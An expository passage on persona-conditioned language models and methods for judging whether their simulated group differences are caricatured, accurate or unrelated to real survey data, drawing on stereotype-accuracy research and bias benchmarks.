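# Stereotype or accurate group knowledge: what language models express when given a persona

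## Personas, group differences and the three possible readings

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many kinds of people wrote the text it learned from, so it can write in many kinds of voice. Persona conditioning means making a model answer as a described kind of person. Most users do this by adding a line or two to the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. A developer can also train the model further on answers from the group in question. Both methods change the answers, but researchers disagree about what the change reflects. It may match real differences between groups, exaggerate them, or have nothing to do with the groups.

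### How a persona prompt works

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed the prompts of 47 earlier papers and then built their own from two parts. The first part names the persona, for example "You are a Hispanic woman", and the second sets the task, such as a survey question with its answer options. Some researchers address the model directly, as in the example. Others write "Think of a Hispanic woman" and ask about that person, or write the start of an interview in which the interviewee states a gender or a race, and let the model continue. They may describe the group in ordinary words, in the language of a form ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only through a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". Across five models, Lutz and colleagues found that interview formats and surnames led to less stereotyped text and to survey answers closer to the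 group's own.

A persona can include much more than race and gender. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adding detail makes the simulated subgroup more specific but leaves fewer real respondents to compare it with.

The best-known use of personas is the simulated survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes persona prompting as the dominant way to build synthetic users, and reports its use beyond political polling, in consumer research and product decisions. Personas are also used for playing characters. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), researchers wrote invented people into the standing instructions of AI agents and had the agents play a game of trust. One of these people was João Ribeiro, a 33-year-old who is unemployed, in debt and thinks of himself first.

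Developers also use descriptions of people to adapt a model to its user. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, income, work and social life, and a model turned the answers into a plain-English summary for the participant's conversation partner. Although this summary describes the listener rather than the speaker, it raises the same problem of how much to infer about a person from a few facts about the groups they belong to.

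### Two groups and one question

Whether a persona's answers are right depends on how real people answer. The World Values Survey asks large samples in dozens of countries the same questions, including some about trust in science. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) compared the answers of 2,202 Americans and 911 Yemenis on a scale where values closer to 10 mean more trust. On average, the Yemenis trusted science more.

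A group difference is the gap between two groups' average answers to one question. Averages hide disagreement within each group. Some Americans trust science completely and some hardly at all, and the same is true of Yemenis. Statisticians usually measure this variation by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one member's answer and the group's average. Dividing the group difference by the standard deviation gives Cohen's *d*. For Americans and Yemenis it is 0.51, a medium-sized difference by convention.

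From *d* one can work out how far the two groups overlap. If the answers in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, then

overlap = 2Φ(−|*d*|/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. A small difference (*d* = 0.2) leaves an overlap of 92%, a medium one (0.5) leaves 80%, and even a large one (0.8) leaves 69%. Americans and Yemenis therefore share about 80% of their responses. Another way to see this is to draw one person at random from each country. Under the same assumptions, the Yemeni will report more trust about 64 times in 100, which beats a coin toss but not by much.

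The difference between the two countries is statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), but with about 3,000 respondents that only establishes that the averages differ. It implies very little about any particular American or Yemeni.

This pair is not unusual. The University of Bath's *More unites us than divides us say researchers*, a summary of the same research, reports that men matched 95% of women's responses on average, and that people from one nation matched 80% of the responses of people from another. But India and Libya overlap by only 42% on trust in science, with averages of 6.05 and 8.92, though Hanel and colleagues note that both averages are on the trusting side of the scale.

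### What counts as a stereotype

The belief that Yemenis trust science more than Americans do is a correct generalisation about a nationality, and whether it is also a stereotype depends on how one defines the term.

In everyday speech a stereotype is false more or less by definition, and for decades many psychologists took the same view. In his influential 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice*, Gordon Allport called a stereotype "an exaggerated belief associated with a category", which rules out accurate stereotypes. Schneider (2004), in *The Psychology of Stereotyping*, lists Allport's definition with thirteen others and finds no real consensus, but he finds that most modern theorists leave error out of the definition. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, do the same, adopting Richard Ashmore and Frances Del Boca's older definition of stereotypes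 as people's beliefs about groups and their individual members.

The case for the neutral definition is partly logical. Psychologists have called almost any belief about almost any group a stereotype. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* argues that such beliefs cannot all be wrong, because then it would be wrong both to think that two groups differ and to think that they do not. If only false beliefs counted as stereotypes, researchers would have to prove a belief false before calling it one, and few have done so. The book chapter *On the Pervasiveness and Logical Incoherence of Defining Stereotypes as Inaccurate* adds that psychologists rely on group differences in their own work. To check a new measure of religiosity, for example, they may see whether Catholic priests score higher on it than atheists.

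Schneider acknowledges that some psychologists object to the neutral definition because the word "stereotype" loses its meaning if it merely refers to a generalisation. He also suspects that most stereotypes exaggerate. Because the neutral definition does not require a stereotype to be wrong, someone has to check whether each one is accurate.

In 1936 the sociologist Richard La Piere examined the belief, common in Fresno, California, that Armenians were dishonest and prone to crime. Lolliot (2024) recounts in *Defining Stereotypes* that 78% of the Armenians in the sample had good or excellent credit records, against 76.6% of the non-Armenians. Armenians made up about 6% of the population but figured in only about 1.5% of arrests. Psychologists call the evidence against which a belief is compared, here the credit and arrest records, the criterion. Without one, nobody can say whether a stereotype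 is accurate.

As Jussim and colleagues explain, "most Dutch people support legal marijuana" can be checked for accuracy, while "I don't like the Dutch" and "girls should wear pink" cannot, because neither describes a group. The same limit applies to language models. Whether or not a model holds beliefs in the ordinary sense, its answers to a survey question can be compared with those of real people. That makes the neutral definition of a stereotype more useful here, because under Allport's definition, calling a persona's output stereotyped would already mean calling it exaggerated.

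### Three readings of the same output

Suppose a researcher asks a model to answer the trust-in-science question several hundred times as an American and several hundred times as a Yemeni, and the two sets of answers differ. There are three ways to interpret the difference.

The first reading is caricature. The Yemeni personas report more trust than the American ones, as real Yemenis do, but the gap is much too large, or personas of the same nationality all give nearly the same answer. If the gap grew from half a standard deviation to one and a half, the overlap between the two groups would fall from 80% to about 45%.

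On the second reading, the model has learned an accurate group tendency. The gap is close to the real one, and the personas disagree among themselves about as much as real Americans and Yemenis do.

The third reading is that the output reflects neither a stereotype nor accurate knowledge of the group. The American personas might express more trust, perhaps because so much English-language writing about science comes from American universities. The gap might shrink until the label makes no difference. Or the personas might differ on some question where the real groups do not.

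Each reading has evidence behind it, and results from the same model can support more than one. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the divergence between countries' answers in simulated surveys as a percentage of the divergence in human surveys. When the prompt said only that the respondent was born in a country and lives there now, four models produced between 184% and 501% of the human divergence. When the prompt described a detailed character, with traits drawn from a fixed list, the same four models produced between 14% and 59%. Chae and colleagues call the first result caricature and the second flattening. They point out that their measure ignores direction, so the score might not change if two countries swapped places. A score of 300% therefore fits the third reading as well as the first, unless someone also checks that the differences run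 in the right direction.

Several "silicon sampling" studies support the accuracy reading. They use personas in place of survey respondents and report promising matches with human data. Other researchers have found little benefit from personas. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two models on more than 70,000 answers from American respondents. Adding demographic personas brought no clear overall improvement, and results on most questions barely changed.

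### Answering as a member and predicting what members say

When a pollster asks a Yemeni woman how much she trusts science, her answer is first-order, meaning that she gives it for herself. The pollster could also ask a person of any nationality how much Yemenis trust science. That calls for a second-order answer, a prediction of what members of a group would say.

In people, stereotypes show up in second-order answers, which are predictions of what others would say. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed participants abstract paintings and inkblots, which have no established meaning. Some participants said what they saw (first-order answers), while others predicted what Republicans and Democrats, women and men, or city and country people would see. The first-order answers varied enormously but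 were almost unrelated to group membership, and the predictions made the groups look moderately more distinct than they were. Two small models from 2024 gave much the same first-order answers whichever persona they had, yet their predictions separated the groups starkly, along lines that matched neither the real participants nor the models' own persona answers. Zhao and colleagues call this "stereotype hallucination", to distinguish it from the exaggeration that Allport described.

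The distinction is harder to apply to a model than to a person. A Yemeni who answers for herself cannot misrepresent Yemenis, because her answer is itself a fact about them. But a model's first-order answer as a Yemeni is already a portrayal, so it can be a stereotype just as a prediction can.

Even so, current models seem able to estimate how a group responds without responding that way in character. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave models that can process images personas such as "You have low vision". Given a persona whose stated eyesight matched a certain level of blur, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still named the objects in clear photos with 98–99% accuracy. When the photos themselves were blurred, it lost accuracy much as people do. Yet when models were asked to estimate how blur affects people, they recovered most of the real effect. A poor persona answer is therefore weak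 evidence that a model lacks knowledge of the group.

Researchers use several names for this contrast. Chen writes of persona answers and estimates. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) draws a similar line between a model's "behavior distribution" and its "knowledge distribution". In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call answering as a member emulation and predicting the group's answers estimation. They find that models with only their initial training on text are better at emulation, while models further trained as assistants are generally better at estimation. They also use the phrase "second-order simulation" for an assistant character playing someone else. This is a proposed explanation for weak persona answers and is unrelated to second-order answers in the sense above.

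### Why the difference matters for alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, and what people want from a model's knowledge of group differences depends on the task. Suppose a model has the difference in trust in science between Americans and Yemenis exactly right. For a researcher testing a questionnaire before paying for a real survey, Yemeni personas with somewhat higher trust are a faithful simulation. But if a health chatbot has a user's profile showing that she comes from Yemen, and leaves out the evidence behind its advice because of the same group difference, she may well be insulted. Because the two groups overlap so much, the chatbot is also quite likely to be wrong about her. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) warns that survey data describe how groups answered in the past and are not predictions about individuals.

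Lutz and colleagues build a similar distinction into their tests. When a persona answers a survey, they expect groups to differ, and they score the model on how well its differences match the real ones. When a persona writes a self-description or a social media bio, they think a model should not differentiate groups by race or gender alone, because doing so reduces people to those traits. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts that models wrote for Hispanic personas were in another language, against at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. The researchers count every such switch as an instance of the "perpetual foreigner" stereotype. Their scoring does not account for how many Hispanic Americans actually write their bios partly in Spanish. If the true figure were near 10%, the same texts would be an accurate simulation of the group, but a user who had asked for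 help with her own bio might still have good reason to object.

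## How the accuracy of a belief about a group is measured

To test a belief about a group, a researcher turns it into something measurable, such as an estimate of the percentage of Hispanic Americans who write their bios partly in Spanish, and compares that with the criterion. The comparison is difficult because a belief can be right in one respect and wrong in another.

The criterion also has to describe the same thing as the belief. In *Chapter 16. What Constitutes Evidence of Stereotype Accuracy?* (2019), the psychologist Lee Jussim separates beliefs about populations, small groups and individuals, and explains that we can rarely infer anything about accuracy at one level from accuracy at another. One Yemeni who distrusts science does not refute the belief that Yemenis trust it more than Americans do on average. Even a large survey leaves some doubt about the average. If the American and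 Yemeni respondents were simple random samples, the margin of error around their difference of 0.51 standard deviations would be about 0.08, so a model that produced a difference of 0.45 could still be right.

### Three kinds of inaccuracy

In 1993 the psychologists Charles Judd and Bernadette Park distinguished three ways a belief about a group can be wrong. Later researchers have built on their framework.

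Stereotypic inaccuracy is error about how closely a group fits its stereotype. To measure it, researchers ask people what percentage of the group has certain attributes. Some attributes are stereotypic (more common in this group than in a comparison group) and the others are counterstereotypic (less common). The score is the average overestimate on the stereotypic attributes minus the average overestimate on the counterstereotypic ones. It is positive when people exaggerate the stereotype and negative when they understate it.

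Valence inaccuracy is error about how good or bad the group is. Researchers calculate it in the same way, from favourable and unfavourable attributes. Someone who exaggerates a group's virtues and vices equally has a high score for stereotypic inaccuracy and a score of zero for valence inaccuracy.

Dispersion inaccuracy is error about how much the members of a group differ from one another. Judd, Park and colleagues (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, measured beliefs about dispersion by asking students to mark a group's average on a scale, and then its highest and lowest members. The distance between the two extremes is the perceived dispersion. Checking its accuracy also requires the real spread. In *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, Judd, Park and Carey Ryan took the real spread from the self-ratings of random samples of group members. They scored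 each person's judgments by their distance from the real values and also by a "sensitivity" correlation, which is high when the person knows which attributes vary most within the group.

### The full-accuracy design

Judd and Park recommend measuring all this with a "full-accuracy design". The judges, who are people from at least two groups, estimate the attributes of their own group and of the other one. Some of the attributes are typical of each group and some are untypical, and both kinds include good and bad ones.

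An experiment that used only part of this design shows why the other parts are needed. In *Framing Interethnic Ideology*, Wolsko, Park and colleagues (2000) asked 83 White American students what percentage of Black Americans and of White Americans had certain attributes, such as being unemployed. About half the students had first read a message in favour of looking past ethnic differences (the color-blind condition), and the rest had read one in favour of appreciating them (the multicultural condition). The researchers took the real percentages from government and private statistics, and counted an attribute as stereotypic of whichever group had the higher percentage. Unemployment, for example, was 10.6% among Black Americans and 5.2% among White Americans.

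Four of the negative attributes were more common among Black Americans. The color-blind students' estimates for these averaged 33.5% for Black Americans, when the real average was 18.3%, and 27.2% for White Americans, when the real average was 9.5%. They overestimated both groups, but White Americans by slightly more, so the gap they perceived was 6.3 points when the real gap was 8.8. If they had estimated only for Black Americans, their answers would have looked like a gross exaggeration of a negative stereotype, because there would have been no way to distinguish a belief about that group from a general tendency to guess high.

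Counterstereotypic attributes matter for a similar reason. Across both target groups, the color-blind students overestimated stereotypic attributes by 5.4 points and counterstereotypic ones by 12.5, so their score for stereotypic inaccuracy was −7.1. The multicultural students overestimated them by 7.3 and 10.9 points, for a score of −3.6. Both halves understated the stereotypes, and the multicultural half was closer to the truth. If the researchers had asked only about stereotypic attributes, they would have found that both halves exaggerated the stereotypes and that the multicultural half did so more.

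The test also needs both positive and negative attributes. The students overestimated negative attributes more than positive ones, by 13.6 points for Black Americans and 8.7 for White Americans. Overall, they judged the groups to be more similar than they are, but their errors still disfavored Black Americans. A single score would have hidden one of these errors. Some of this pattern may come from how people guess. The negative and counterstereotypic attributes were rarer than their opposites, and people who are unsure and guess toward the middle of the scale will overestimate rare attributes.

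Every judge was White, so the experiment does not show what caused the errors. If Black students had made the same errors, the likely cause would be something both groups share, such as news coverage or the difficulty of guessing percentages. If they had not, an outsider's bias would be more likely. A second group of judges also gives some protection against a faulty criterion. When official statistics undercount something, both groups appear to be off by the same extra amount, so they can still be compared fairly.

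In the first part of a 1995 study by Judd and colleagues, 46 Black and 48 White first-year students judged both groups on 17 attributes. To choose the attributes, the researchers had interviewed a few Black and White students. They kept an attribute if the Black and White interviewees agreed on which group it was typical of and whether it was good or bad.

A language model belongs to no group, but researchers can still copy most of this design. They can ask about several groups, include both kinds of attributes, and have the model predict both groups' answers, once with a Black persona and once with a White one. This gives second-order answers about each group from a simulated member and a simulated outsider.

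### Cronbach's warning

Judd and Park refined an older criticism. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to measuring a person's accuracy by adding up the differences between their judgments and the criterion. The total combines several components, so two people can have the same total for unrelated reasons.

Jussim uses a baseball example in *Chapter 12. Accuracy* to show that a correct prediction can have several explanations. He once correctly predicted that Mike Piazza would hit a home run with the bases loaded. He may have known something about Piazza at that moment, thought Piazza was a good hitter in general, expected home runs from every batter, or thought well of all baseball players.

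A model that answers for several groups can be accurate in four ways. Its answers can match the general level of the groups' real answers, which Cronbach called elevation. They can reflect which groups give higher answers overall (differential elevation). They can reflect which questions get high answers from every group, which Cronbach called stereotype accuracy, although it does not concern differences between groups. They can also reflect which groups give higher answers to which questions (differential accuracy). Persona conditioning is of little use without some differential accuracy.

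The components are easy to mix up. For example, suppose groups A and B answer five questions on a scale from 0 to 100, and a model gives the same answers whichever group its persona belongs to.

| Average answer | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 44 | 70 | 24 | 70 | 72 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Model, with either persona | 42 | 65 | 27 | 60 | 71 |

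The model's answers correlate at 0.98 with group A's and at 0.97 with group B's. They differ from each group's answers by 4.2 points on average and never by more than 10. The model scores this well without distinguishing between the groups at all, because its answers reflect the general tendency to agree with question 5 and reject question 3. A researcher who reported these figures could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model simulates both groups well.

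Advocates of the component approach often argue that studying accuracy requires separating the components. Jussim disagrees, because a simple correlation already removes many of the biases that worried Cronbach. For example, adding 10 points to every answer leaves the correlation unchanged, so elevation doesn't affect it. But as the table shows, general knowledge of the questions still raises a correlation computed within one group. A fairly simple remedy is to subtract group B's average from group A's on each question, do the same for the model's answers, and score the differences. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common.

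### The formulas

Let *t*ᵢ be the true group difference on question *i*, let *m*ᵢ be the believed or simulated difference, and let *n* be the number of questions. A bar over a letter stands for the average over all questions. The two measures of discrepancy accuracy are

mean signed discrepancy = (1/*n*) Σ (*m*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)

mean absolute discrepancy = (1/*n*) Σ |*m*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|

*Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* uses both absolute and signed errors to score Korean and American participants' guesses about their peers. The absolute error measures how far off a guess was, and the signed error shows whether it was too high or too low. Signed errors can cancel out, so their average can be near zero even when the individual guesses are poor. When the guesses are about differences between groups, some of the true differences are negative, so it helps to count an error as positive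 whenever it makes a difference too large in its real direction. The signed average then measures exaggeration, much as Judd and Park's score for stereotypic inaccuracy does.

Correlational accuracy and the slope are

*r* = Σ (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) / √[Σ (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² × Σ (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²]

slope = Σ (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*) / Σ (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the simulated differences across questions and divided by that of the true differences. The correlation therefore reflects only the pattern of the differences, while the slope also depends on how large the simulated differences are relative to the true ones.

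Finally, dispersion accuracy compares the spread of answers within one group:

spread ratio = standard deviation of simulated members / standard deviation of real members

A ratio below 1 indicates homogenisation. Computing the ratio for each question before averaging is safer, because the answers within a group may be too uniform on one question and too varied on another.

Noise in the human data affects these measures unequally. When the survey samples are small, the measured differences scatter around the true ones, which pulls the slope toward zero. If a fifth of the variance in the measured human differences is sampling noise, a perfectly accurate model will have a slope of about 0.8, which can be mistaken for flattening.

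### When to call a belief accurate

Jussim and his colleagues have proposed cut-offs for how close a belief must be to the criterion to count as accurate, though no formula determines where these should fall. They call a belief accurate if it is within 10 percentage points or a quarter of a standard deviation of the criterion. A belief outside that range but within 20 points or half a standard deviation is partly accurate and partly inaccurate, and anything further off is inaccurate. When accuracy is measured by correlation, they count 0.40 or above as accurate, 0.25 to 0.40 as moderately accurate, and anything lower as inaccurate. A common conversion adds half the correlation to 50%, so a correlation of 0.40 can be pictured as a yes-or-no judgment that is right 70% of the time.

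These cut-offs suit beliefs about how common something is in a group. They are lenient for beliefs about differences between groups, because many real differences are small. Someone who denies a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations is off by only 0.2, so they count as accurate. In the invented example, the model whose answers don't change with its persona is within 10 points of the true difference on four questions out of five. Any model is therefore worth comparing with a baseline that always predicts no difference.

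The cut-offs can also give different verdicts on the same population, depending on whose belief one scores. A personal stereotype is what one individual believes. A consensual stereotype is what people in a sample or a culture share, and researchers usually measure it by averaging everybody's estimates. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person. If each of *N* judges has a correlation of *r* with the criterion and their errors are independent, the correlation for their average is

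*r* / √[*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*N*]

The psychology news site PsyPost reports that in a study of gender stereotypes by Alice Eagly and Judith Hall, individual judges had an average correlation of 0.54, and collective judgments were more accurate. If such judges made independent errors, the average of 25 of them would reach a correlation of 0.95. Judges who share mistakes do worse, because averaging doesn't remove those mistakes. For example, if every judge estimates a difference at three times its true size, the average estimate will be too large by the same factor.

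Asking one language model the same question several hundred times and averaging the answers removes random variation between runs, but not errors the model learned in training, since every run repeats them. The average is therefore more like a precise measurement of one person's opinion than a consensus among many people.

### Four models and five questions

In the invented example, the true differences between groups A and B are 4, 10, −6, 20 and 2 points. Four other models, also invented, each simulate both groups and produce the differences below.

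| Model | Simulated differences | Correlation | Slope | Mean absolute discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricaturing | 12, 30, −18, 60, 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.8 |
| Flattening | 0.8, 2, −1.2, 4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| Accurate | 5, 9, −7, 18, 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| Unrelated | 15, −10, 12, 3, −8 | −0.32 | −0.37 | 15.2 |

The caricaturing model triples every true difference and the flattening model divides it by five, yet both have perfect correlations. The accurate model's correlation is slightly lower because it makes small errors that follow no pattern. A study that reports only correlations can therefore rule out the unrelated model but cannot distinguish between the other three.

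A model can get a high correlation even if only the directions of its answers are right. If it answered 10, 10, −10, 10 and 10, its answers would not distinguish large differences from small ones, but the correlation would still be 0.69, far above Jussim's cut-off for accuracy.

The mean absolute discrepancy has the opposite weakness. By this measure, the caricaturing model, which gets every direction right, is worse than the unrelated model, which gets three of the five wrong. The flattening model scores fairly well at 6.7, but a model that produced no differences would score 8.4, so most of the flattening model's good result comes from keeping its differences close to zero.

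Cronbach's warning applies here too, and one can see it exactly by squaring the errors. If *S*ₘ and *S*ₜ are the standard deviations of the simulated and the true differences across questions, then

mean squared discrepancy = (*m̄* − *t̄*)² + (*S*ₘ − *S*ₜ)² + 2*S*ₘ*S*ₜ(1 − *r*)

The last term is the part that comes from having the wrong pattern. It makes up none of the caricaturing model's total of 445 and 94% of the unrelated model's total of 247. Dividing the caricaturing model's answers by three would make them perfect, but no rescaling could correct the unrelated model's answers.

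The signed discrepancy counts errors as positive when they enlarge a real difference, which distinguishes exaggeration from the other patterns. The caricaturing model scores 16.8, the accurate one 0 and the flattening one −6.7. But the unrelated model scores −10.8, so it looks like an even stronger case of flattening, because the measure treats a difference in the wrong direction as one that is much too small. Wolsko and colleagues' negative scores have the same limitation, since an average understatement may hide some beliefs that are wrong about the direction of the difference.

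The five questions here illustrate the arithmetic, but a real study needs far more. With only five, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation can also depend on how the questions are worded. If question 3 asked for disagreement instead of agreement, the true difference would be 6 instead of −6, and the unrelated model's answer would be −12. Its correlation would then change from −0.32 to 0.10, even though the model and the groups were the same. Counting how many differences the model gets in the right direction avoids this problem, as does fitting the slope through zero.

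### Adding spread

All the scores in the table use averages, so they don't measure errors in the spread of answers within each group. The true difference on question 4 is 20 points. Suppose the answers within each group have a standard deviation of 20, so that Cohen's *d* is 1 and the groups overlap by 62%. The accurate model gives a difference of 18 points. If its simulated members have a standard deviation of only 5, the spread ratio is 0.25, *d* rises to 3.6 and the overlap falls to 7%. The simulated groups would then be caricatures despite their nearly correct averages, because nearly every member of group A would answer higher than nearly every member of group B.

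For the same reason, it matters which standard deviation a study uses. Dividing the simulated difference by the human standard deviation gives 0.9, which is about right. Dividing it by the model's own gives 3.6, which makes the difference look hugely exaggerated when the actual fault is that the simulated members are too alike. Some researchers avoid the choice by reporting how much of the total variation in answers the group label explains, but a larger gap and a narrower spread both raise that figure.

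Together, the scores point toward the three readings as follows.

| Correlation of differences | Slope | Mean absolute discrepancy | Spread ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Well above 1 | Large | Any | Caricature: differences too large |
| High | Near 1 | Small | Well below 1 | Caricature: members too alike |
| High | Near 1 | Small | Near 1 | Accurate group tendency |
| High | Between 0 and 1, well below 1 | Close to that of a model with no differences | Any | Neither: differences flattened |
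| Undefined | 0 | Equal to the average size of the true differences | Any | Neither: the persona has no effect |
| Near zero or negative | Any | Usually large | Any | Neither: differences unrelated to the real ones |

"Near" and "well above" have no agreed thresholds, and some results will fall between two rows. Flattening is the hardest to classify. A model with a slope of 0.2 simulates the groups poorly, but if the correlation is high, its answers still reflect which group is higher on which question, and perhaps a researcher could recover the real differences by rescaling. A model can also have a correlation and a slope of 1 while placing group A 15 points too high on every question. The signed discrepancy, calculated without reversing any signs, would reveal this error.

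### What bias benchmarks measure instead

Bias benchmarks, which test language models for stereotypes, often measure how strongly a model links a group to an attribute. Many of them produce none of the scores in this table. One common type compares two sentences, such as "Boys are good at math" and "Girls are good at math". A model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The researcher takes the logarithm of the probability of "are good at math" after each group, adjusts for length, and subtracts one from the other. If the phrase is more likely after "Boys", the result counts as a bias toward linking boys with math.

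*The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) argues that two sentences are not enough to establish even the direction of a link between a group and a trait. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, "are good at math" scored −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls". Values closer to zero mean a higher probability, so the model appears to link girls with being good at mathematics. But "are bad at math" scored −3.26 after "Boys" and −2.78 after "Girls", so by the same method the model also appears to link girls with being bad at it.

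Stepanova and colleagues measured how often language models prefer both an attribute and its opposite for the same group. They had other models write an opposite for each stereotype in an existing collection, in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Native speakers checked a sample and accepted more than nine in ten of the opposites. The researchers then tested nine model versions on an average of 176 stereotypes per language. The models preferred both the attribute and its opposite for 17 to 30% of the stereotypes.

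The proposed remedy is to subtract the result for the opposite attribute from the result for the original one. For the mathematics example, this gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, a slight link between boys and being good at mathematics, which is the reverse of what the original pair of sentences suggested. Judd and Park need counterstereotypic attributes for much the same reason. A model may assign a higher probability to almost any phrase after "Girls", just as a student may overestimate every percentage, and in both cases comparison with the opposite attribute removes the general tendency. Stepanova and colleagues also propose an unsigned score, based on how much information the group gives about the choice between the two attributes. This score is better for comparing models and languages, but it doesn't show which group is linked to which attribute.

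These corrections make the measurement more consistent, but it still depends on the wording. When the researchers split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two random halves, the rankings of stereotypes by strength from the two halves correlated only moderately, at about 0.6 to 0.7. Even a consistent measurement of association would not measure accuracy, because there is no criterion to compare it with. If "good at math" and "bad at math" were the only possible continuations, the figures above would give "good" a probability of about 53% after "Boys" and 49% after "Girls". These percentages describe only the relative likelihood of two phrases, not how many boys and girls are good at mathematics.

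Stepanova and colleagues acknowledge that a correct value for the strength of such an association is difficult, if not impossible, to obtain. They checked their method on everyday objects, whose associations people largely agree on, and found that the models' scores reliably separated objects people describe as hot from those they describe as cold. This is good evidence that the method detects associations, but nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for boys and girls.

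The accuracy of a stereotype is hard to measure partly because of how it is worded. Linguists call a sentence like "Boys are good at math" a generic, because it describes a group without saying how many members it applies to. People accept that ducks lay eggs, although no male duck does. Bian and Cimpian, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, argue that generic beliefs are only weakly related to statistics. They conclude that if stereotypes are generic beliefs, then Jussim's evidence, which comes from people's numerical estimates, is largely irrelevant to whether stereotypes are accurate. Their objection applies somewhat to benchmark sentences and to the bios that personas write. It applies much less to survey answers, because the average answers of simulated Yemenis and Americans are numbers that can be compared with the averages of real ones.

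Benchmarks of this kind also treat the absence of any association as the ideal. For example, a perfectly unbiased model gets zero on Stepanova and colleagues' unsigned score. The same standard would rate the flattening model as less biased than the accurate one on the five survey questions, though it may be a sensible goal for a chatbot that is helping a pupil with mathematics.

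## How accurate people's stereotypes are

Language models learn about groups largely from what people write about them. If people's beliefs about groups were mostly wrong, a model that learned those beliefs perfectly would be wrong too. Psychologists have checked many of these beliefs against real data and found that their accuracy depends heavily on the type of group.

### Race, gender, age and politics

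Jussim's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* summarises his research group's reviews of more than 50 studies. Nearly all the correlations between a sample's average beliefs about groups (consensual stereotypes) and the groups' actual characteristics are above 0.50. About half of the correlations for individual people's beliefs (personal stereotypes) are also above 0.50. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large. The personal correlations are the fairer comparison with those effects, because consensual correlations benefit somewhat from averaging many people's estimates, which removes random error, and most effects in social psychology don't have that advantage.

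These totals combine types of group with very different results. The table gives the share of correlations above each of two thresholds, for studies whose criterion, such as census figures or a nationally representative sample, described the group being judged.

| Correlations | Race | Gender | Politics | Nationality | Other (occupations, college majors and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensual, above 0.30 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 43% | 100% |
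| Consensual, above 0.50 | 95% | 94% | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Personal, above 0.30 | 47% | 79% | 89% | – | 100% |
| Personal, above 0.50 | 18% | 58% | 33% | – | 63% |

Jussim's cut-off for accuracy is a correlation of 0.40, so the share that passes lies between the shares above 0.30 and above 0.50. For race, 95% of the consensual correlations pass, but only 18 to 47% of the personal ones do. A class of students can be right about racial differences on average even if most of its members know them only roughly.

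Fewer studies report how far beliefs are from the criterion in percentage points or standard deviations. Among 34 studies of race, ethnicity and gender, those that reported this found that accurate consensual judgments (within 10 points or a quarter of a standard deviation) were the largest category, and sometimes the majority. The inaccurate ones understated real differences more often than they exaggerated them. In their 2018 review, Jussim and colleagues conclude, a little more cautiously, that Americans and Canadians are no more likely to exaggerate these differences than to understate them. Either way, Allport's "exaggerated belief" poorly describes the typical belief about race or gender. Beliefs about how personality changes with age are also fairly accurate in samples from many countries, although people tend to exaggerate the changes.

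Political stereotypes follow a different pattern, in which Americans generally know which party or camp is higher on which attitude but often overestimate the gap by half a standard deviation or more. For instance, they may believe that a real difference of 0.5 standard deviations is 1.0, which would mean the two groups overlap by 62% rather than 80%. People exaggerate differences in morals, values, personality and policy views, and the most extreme partisans exaggerate most. These beliefs correlate highly with the real differences but overstate their size, as a caricature does, so a model that exaggerates the gap between Democrats and Republicans could simply be reproducing what Americans believe. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, and nobody knows whether people elsewhere exaggerate political differences in the same way.

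### The direction and size of gender differences

The largest review of a single kind of stereotype is *The kernel of truth in gender stereotypes*, by the psychologists Alice Eagly and Judith Hall. They advised readers to think of the kernel as large, like an avocado's, and not small, like an apple's. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude depending on the criterion* that the review covered 57 studies from 27 papers, published between 1975 and 2021. Some studies compared stereotypes with self-reports, and others used archives such as census data and university records.

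Across 673 comparisons, people were right 85% of the time about whether men or women were higher on an attribute. Guessing would give about 50%. In the 41 studies that reported correlations, these averaged 0.77 for consensual beliefs and 0.54 for individual beliefs.

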